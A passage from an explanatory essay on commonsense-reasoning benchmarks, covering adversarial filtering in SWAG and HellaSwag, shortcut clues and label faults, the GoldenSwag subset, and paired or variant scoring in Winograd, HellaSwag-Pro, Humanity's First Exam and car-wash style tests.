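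The best case for filtering comes from Le Bras and colleagues, who first tested AFLite on artificial data with misleading clues planted in 75% of the examples. AFLite removed most of those examples. Afterwards, a simple model that had relied on the clues failed, while a more flexible one could still solve the real problem. So filtering can make a dataset harder by removing misleading clues, at least when the clues were planted deliberately.

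They also trained RoBERTa-large on a filtered third of SNLI and tested it on other datasets. One of these, HANS, has sentence pairs in which the second shares words with the first but does not follow from it, such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog".

| Test | All of SNLI | Random third | Filtered third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, shared stretch of words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
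| HANS, shared phrase | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Items needing world knowledge or common sense | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |

After training on the filtered third, the model relied less on shared words, even though that third contained far fewer examples than the full dataset. This is good evidence that the filter had removed real shortcuts. But on the items that need everyday knowledge, the model did best after training on a random third. A harder dataset is therefore not necessarily better for teaching everyday knowledge, and it may not be better for testing it either. A model may get a question wrong because the question requires knowledge of how the world works, but also because it is ambiguous, badly written or mislabelled.

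### Faults that came back

Filtering HellaSwag's endings against BERT-large left clues that a related but better-trained model could use. Tamborrino and colleagues found in 2020 that RoBERTa-large, with no training on HellaSwag, scored 50.8% when it ranked the endings without the context, and only eight points more with it.

Chizhov and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten newer models. They removed the context but kept the subject of the final sentence where there was one. The table combines both sets of results. "All endings shown" means that the model received the four endings together and named one. In the other rows, the researchers ranked the endings by word probabilities.

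| Model | Without the context | With the context | Share of the gain over chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 50.8% | 58.8% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47% | 62% | 59% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 65% | 87% | 65% |
| OLMo 2 32B, all endings shown | 50% | 86% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, all endings shown | 70% | 92% | 67% |

Without the context, RoBERTa-large kept 75% of its gain on SWAG and the same share on HellaSwag. The newer models kept less, but usually more than half.

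On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same when the context was removed. The result was similar when the researchers replaced the context with "Lorem ipsum" filler text. They concluded that the context is not decisive in about 68% of cases and that HellaSwag does not accurately measure commonsense reasoning.

The 68% overstates the problem, because two sets of mostly correct answers will often agree anyway. OLMo 2 32B was right 87% of the time with the context and 65% without it. If the two results had nothing to do with each other, its answers would still match on about 58% of questions:

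0.87 × 0.65 + 0.13 × 0.35 / 3 ≈ 0.58

The observed figure was 74%. The excess shows that the endings influence the model's choice in both conditions, and the 65% accuracy without the context shows this more directly.

Chizhov and colleagues audited the questions themselves by having the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet label all 10,042 in the validation set. The first round checked for bad grammar and nonsense, and the second for faulty answer keys and equally good alternative answers.

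| Fault, according to Claude | All | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense in at least one distractor | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Nonsense in the gold ending | 1.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| More than one good answer | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| No sensible answer | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Wrong ending marked as correct | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

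HellaSwag thus has nonsensical distractors, as SWAG did, but they are more fluent. HellaSwag's makers wanted distractors that people would find ridiculous, so they might not regard the 84.5% as a fault. But only 1.5% of the gold endings contain nonsense, so a model has an obvious way to tell them from the distractors.

Chizhov and colleagues attribute the figure for ungrammatical ActivityNet contexts to GPT, but GPT wrote only the distractors, and the contexts came from crowd workers' captions. These contexts often stop in the middle of a sentence, which Claude may have counted as an error. SWAG uses captions from the same collection, so it should have much the same problem, whatever the true rate.

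Nobody knows precisely how many questions have several good answers. Claude labelled 31.3% of the ActivityNet questions this way, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the later review, labelled 11.7%. Chizhov and colleagues also asked two people to annotate 100 questions. The alternatives that the two considered equally good overlapped by only 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). They agreed on whether any distractor was implausible in itself for just 40% of the questions, but agreed on which ending was best for 86%.

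Qwen 2.5 32B, when shown all four endings, still chose the gold ending on 83% of the questions that Claude judged to have no sensible answer. If Claude judged them correctly, Qwen may have picked the least bad option, as a person would, but it could also have recognized human writing or memorized the text.

### New problems and a cleaned subset

Memorization is a bigger concern for HellaSwag than for SWAG because WikiHow is a public website, and a model trained on web pages may have read both the context and its real continuation. *Llama 2* (2023) reports sufficient evidence that overlap between the model's training data and benchmark text had raised scores on only two of the benchmarks tested, one of which was HellaSwag. The 70-billion-parameter model appeared to benefit more than the 7-billion-parameter one.

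In 2019, BERT-large scored lower on WikiHow than on ActivityNet, but the models that Chizhov and colleagues tested scored lower on ActivityNet. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, reports gaps of up to 15 points between the sources for stronger models and almost none for its own. Its developers investigated the gaps as a possible sign of leaked text. Leakage would explain some models' high scores on WikiHow, but so would the length of the endings, which had made WikiHow easier for people from the start. Memorization cannot explain all the results, because many of the answers that models kept when the context was removed were wrong.

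Ending length became a clue to the answer. Llama 3.2 1B answered 72% of the questions correctly when the gold ending was the longest and 59% when a distractor was. Words tend to become easier to predict as a text goes on, so a long ending can get a higher average probability per word. The earlier check on SWAG tested only a rule that picks the shortest ending, so SWAG could have a similar effect.

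Chizhov and colleagues offer a cleaned subset called GoldenSwag. They removed questions with a faulty context, a faulty gold ending, grammatical errors in the distractors, more than one good answer, or answers of very different lengths. They also removed any question that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the context. This left 1,525 questions, or 15.2% of the original validation set.

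The larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and the smaller ones scored lower. Without the context, the smaller models scored below chance. The last filter caused much of this drop because it removed the questions the models had guessed correctly. GoldenSwag is therefore also adversarially filtered, and a model outside the original ten may still find clues in its endings.

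## Testing whether a model applies everyday knowledge consistently

Researchers who use GoldenSwag still ask each question only once, in one wording, with the right answer among the options. Whether that is enough is a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is named for. A score on a commonsense test could reflect three abilities. The first is picking the right option once. The second is keeping the right answer when someone rewords the question, and changing it when someone changes a detail that matters. The third is using the knowledge unprompted, such as remembering that washing a car requires the car when planning an errand. People with common sense can usually do all three, but SWAG tests only the first.

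Trichelair and colleagues counted the clues in SWAG's machine-written distractors as a threat to internal validity. A result has internal validity if only the proposed explanation accounts for it, and external validity if it carries over to other settings.

### Changing the context of a SWAG question

One SWAG question begins "Someone is lifting the pinata. The pinata". The sensible ending is "falls on the ground". The other three endings are "drops from the swings", "bounces bigger than a third" and "slumps across his shoulder back".

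If the first sentence described someone lifting the piñata onto his shoulder, the ending about his shoulder would be the best one, once its grammar was corrected. If it described him tying the piñata firmly to a branch, none of the four endings would fit. A reader who follows the scene would change the answer each time.

SWAG does not test whether a model applies everyday knowledge consistently, because its scored questions aren't paired with versions edited to make a different ending correct. A model that picks "falls on the ground" because things in videos often fall gets full credit, even if it would pick the same ending after an edit made it wrong. Adding edited versions would be difficult because many of the wrong endings are too garbled to be correct in any context.

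Pairs of questions with the same four endings but different answers would also prevent a model from getting both right using only the clues in SWAG's endings. A model that ignores the context will choose the same ending both times and get at least one question wrong.

### Credit only for the whole pair

Another commonsense test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, already consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Researchers nevertheless used to score each sentence separately.

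Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed giving every group of close variants the score of its worst answer:

group score = minⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here f(xⱼ) is 1 if the model answers variant j correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so a group with any wrong answer scores 0. With two options per sentence, guessing gives 50% on single sentences and 25% on pairs.

RoBERTa-large was tested with this paired scoring both with and without training on WinoGrande, a larger set of similar sentences. Without that training, the model did an adapted version of the task, in which it filled in "large" or "small" itself. The last column follows from the other two because twins have opposite answers, so a model that gets exactly one of them right must have chosen the same option both times.

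| RoBERTa-large | Single sentences | Both twins right | Same option for both twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, trained | 89.71% | 79.41% | 21% |
| WinoGrande, trained | 71.49% | 58.45% | 26% |
| Winograd, untrained | 73.91% | 47.83% | 52% |
| WinoGrande, untrained | 54.86% | 12.50% | 85% |

On the Winograd sentences, the trained model's only mistakes came from giving the same answer to both twins in a pair. This made one of the two answers right, so the usual scoring gave it half credit. Elazar and colleagues describe the untrained models as performing randomly, but guessing would give 25%, twice the reported 12.50%. The untrained model apparently preferred one word and mostly chose it, whichever object the sentence was about.

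A model can pass paired scoring without everyday knowledge if clues give away the answers to both sentences in a pair. When the researchers deleted the nouns the pronoun could refer to, such as "trophy" and "suitcase", from the Winograd sentences, the trained model still got 40% of the pairs right, 15 points above chance.

A model can also be consistent but wrong. Trichelair and colleagues swapped names such as Emma and Janie in Winograd sentences, so that the right answer switched too. A rule-based system that searched the web changed its answer about 90% of the time, as it should, but scored only about 57% on the full test. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that weaker models can likewise give the same wrong answer repeatedly when a question is reworded.

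### What people score under the same rule

A stricter scoring rule lowers people's scores as well as models'. In *Possible Stories*, Ashida and Sugawara (2022) measured the drop using a dataset similar to a paired version of SWAG. It has 4,533 questions on 1,313 short stories, and all the questions about a story have the same four endings to choose from. In one story, Cindy puts a fence around her vegetables to keep out groundhogs. One question asks which ending is most likely if there were other hungry animals, and the answer is that something still eats the vegetables. Another asks for the best outcome for her crops, and the answer is a good harvest.

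| | Single questions | All questions on a story |
|---|---|---|
| People (vote of three) | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| DeBERTaV3-large, trained on RACE | 60.2% | 19.9% |
| The same, also trained on Possible Stories | 92.1% | 74.7% |

People's scores fell 16 points under the stricter rule, which requires getting every question about a story right. Random mistakes could account for this drop even if people have the everyday knowledge being tested. There are about 3.4 questions per story, so someone who gets each one right 92.5% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would get all of them right for about 77% of the stories (0.925^3.4). A model's drop under this rule is therefore evidence against it only if people's scores drop much less.

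In the last row, training on a few thousand examples brought the model almost level with people, even under the stricter rule. As with SWAG, it is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from knowledge of everyday events and how much from practice with the task.

### HellaSwag-Pro

Li, Li and colleagues (2025, *HellaSwag-Pro*) made seven variants of each of 1,600 questions, half from HellaSwag and half from a Chinese counterpart they built. A language model, Qwen-Max, drafted the variants, and people checked them. In one original question, a lady walks up to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole. The right ending is that she stands and lifts the weight over her head.

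| Variant | What the new question asks | Answer marked as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Problem restatement | The same thing in other words | She hoists the barbell above her head |
| Reverse conversion | What happened before she lifted the weight | She walked to a barbell and grabbed the pole |
| Causal inference | Why she lifted it | She is doing a weightlifting exercise |
| Sentence ordering | The order of three shuffled sentences | She walks up, bends down, lifts |
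| Scenario refinement | What she does after deciding not to lift it | She "swings and lands in her arms" |
| Negative transformation | What she will *not* do | She "swings and lands in her arms" |
| Critical testing | What she does after postponing her workout | None of the four endings |

The team tested 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier. These are some of the English results:

| | Original questions | Variants | Original and variant both right |
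|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6% | 96.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.1% | 66.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.0% | 47.8% | 35.1% |

People found the variants no harder than the originals, while GPT-4o lost 18 points. The last column averages over pairs of an original and one variant, so guessing would give about 6%. The paper gives chance as 0.0015%, which is the probability of guessing an original and all seven variants correctly.

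The human scores are slightly inconsistent. People missed 4.4% of the originals and 4.0% of the variants. If they answered the same questions in both conditions, they failed at most 8.4% of the pairs, so their joint score should be at least 91.6%, which is higher than the reported figure. People still scored far higher than every model.

The models handled plain rewording well. They did worst on the variant with "not", averaging 9%, well below chance. They probably often chose an ending that would have fitted without the "not", but flaws in the questions may also partly explain the low score. In the published example, the right answer makes the sentence read "The lady will not swings and lands in her arms", while two of the wrong answers are grammatical. The researchers scored most of the open models by word probabilities, which lowers the scores of ungrammatical answers. The scenario-refinement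 example is worse, because a lady who decides not to lift a barbell is more likely to pull it forward, one of the wrong answers, than to land in her own arms.

GPT-4o's errors also seem to have depended more on the form of the question than on its subject. It got 71% of the variants right when it had answered the original correctly, and 63% when it hadn't. If the errors had come mainly from a lack of knowledge about what people do with barbells, GPT-4o should have been much more likely to miss the variants after missing the original.

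Other researchers have reworded whole benchmarks. According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), one such study found that scores fell significantly but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. An ordinary benchmark may therefore be a better guide to which model is stronger than to how reliably any model will answer.

### Humanity's First Exam

The models tested in HellaSwag-Pro are now old, but a test from November 2026 covers some of the strongest available. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families. Each family has a starting question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

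The researchers kept a starting question only if people could solve it without special expertise and a model's failure would look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The test is therefore good at finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strictest rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four of the family's questions correctly across repeated attempts. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they could solve these tasks but did not always do so.

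Some of the drop is simple arithmetic, as it was for people on Possible Stories. A model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. If passing a family takes four right answers to each of the four questions, or 16 in all, that model would pass only 61% of the families. A score of 85.8% would then mean that the mistakes cluster on a few questions, which would point to particular weaknesses rather than occasional slips.

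Most of those weaknesses have little to do with SWAG. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the main types as misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. Only 16 of the 544 questions come under commonsense and physical reasoning, so the overall score is weak evidence about how well the best models handle everyday knowledge in text.

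Kelly and colleagues call a task elementary if a majority of people can complete it, which doesn't mean that everyone gets it right every time. Someone who can count mugs may still miscount in one picture out of four, so it is fairer to compare 85.8% with people's score on whole families than with 100%.

### Using knowledge that the question doesn't mention

The questions in all these tests make it fairly clear what knowledge they are about. In the car-wash problem described earlier, however, a model asked whether to walk or drive 50 metres has to consider the car without being prompted. Wu and colleagues built 1,145 questions with a hidden trap of this kind, keeping those that a strong model had failed. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the twelve models they tested, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of the twelve did so less than 30% of the time.

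A right answer to such a question can also mislead. A model may recommend driving because it has thought of the car, or because it tends to recommend driving. A different team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated the two by removing the requirement. Someone who is only buying a gift card at the car wash can walk. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by a small edit and calculated

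selectivity = P(A | requirement applies) − P(A | requirement removed)

where A is the action that meets the requirement, such as driving. A model that always drives scores 0, and one that drives only when it needs to scores 1.

| | A when the requirement applies | A when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
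| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect when tested only on questions where the requirement applies, but it ranked fourth of ten models on selectivity. Nine of the ten models scored below people. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed, then calculated the score from those same ratings.

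### Missing knowledge or unreliable use

These failures may mean that the models never had the knowledge. If a model gives the same answer after the deciding detail has changed, its first answer can't have depended on that detail, and was correct only through a general preference for that answer or by luck. This explanation fits the untrained RoBERTa-large well, since it chose the same word for both sentences in 85% of the WinoGrande twin pairs.

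Wu and colleagues favour the other reading, that the model has the knowledge but doesn't reliably apply it. They retested four models on questions the models had failed. When they pointed out the obstacle or asked about it without the surrounding task, over 90% of the answers became correct. However, they repeated only the questions on which a model had noticed the obstacle and gone along with the request anyway, so it isn't surprising that the models had the knowledge in those cases. The result doesn't show what the models knew when they hadn't noticed anything wrong. GLM-5.1 noticed nothing wrong on 29% of all questions, the lowest rate among the four, and DeepSeek-R1 on 60%, the highest.

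*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) provides a cleaner example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in 100 of 100 trials when it received only instructions for structured reasoning. When the same instructions were part of two longer prompts, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with the other. The model could evidently work out that the car has to be at the car wash, but whether it did so depended on unrelated text in the prompt.

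Li and colleagues asked seven open models whether to walk or drive to a car wash, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. The models' preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips, but they leaned more towards driving for the car wash, by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models still recommended walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. They seem to have taken the need for the car into account but weighed it against the short distance, when it should have led them to recommend driving at any distance, as people would.

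People are not perfectly consistent either. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), participants retook everyday reasoning questions they had got wrong, and their two answers agreed only moderately. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a person lacks the knowledge, and the same should be true of a model. SWAG has no human score under a paired rule, because the workers behind its human baseline saw only one version of each question.
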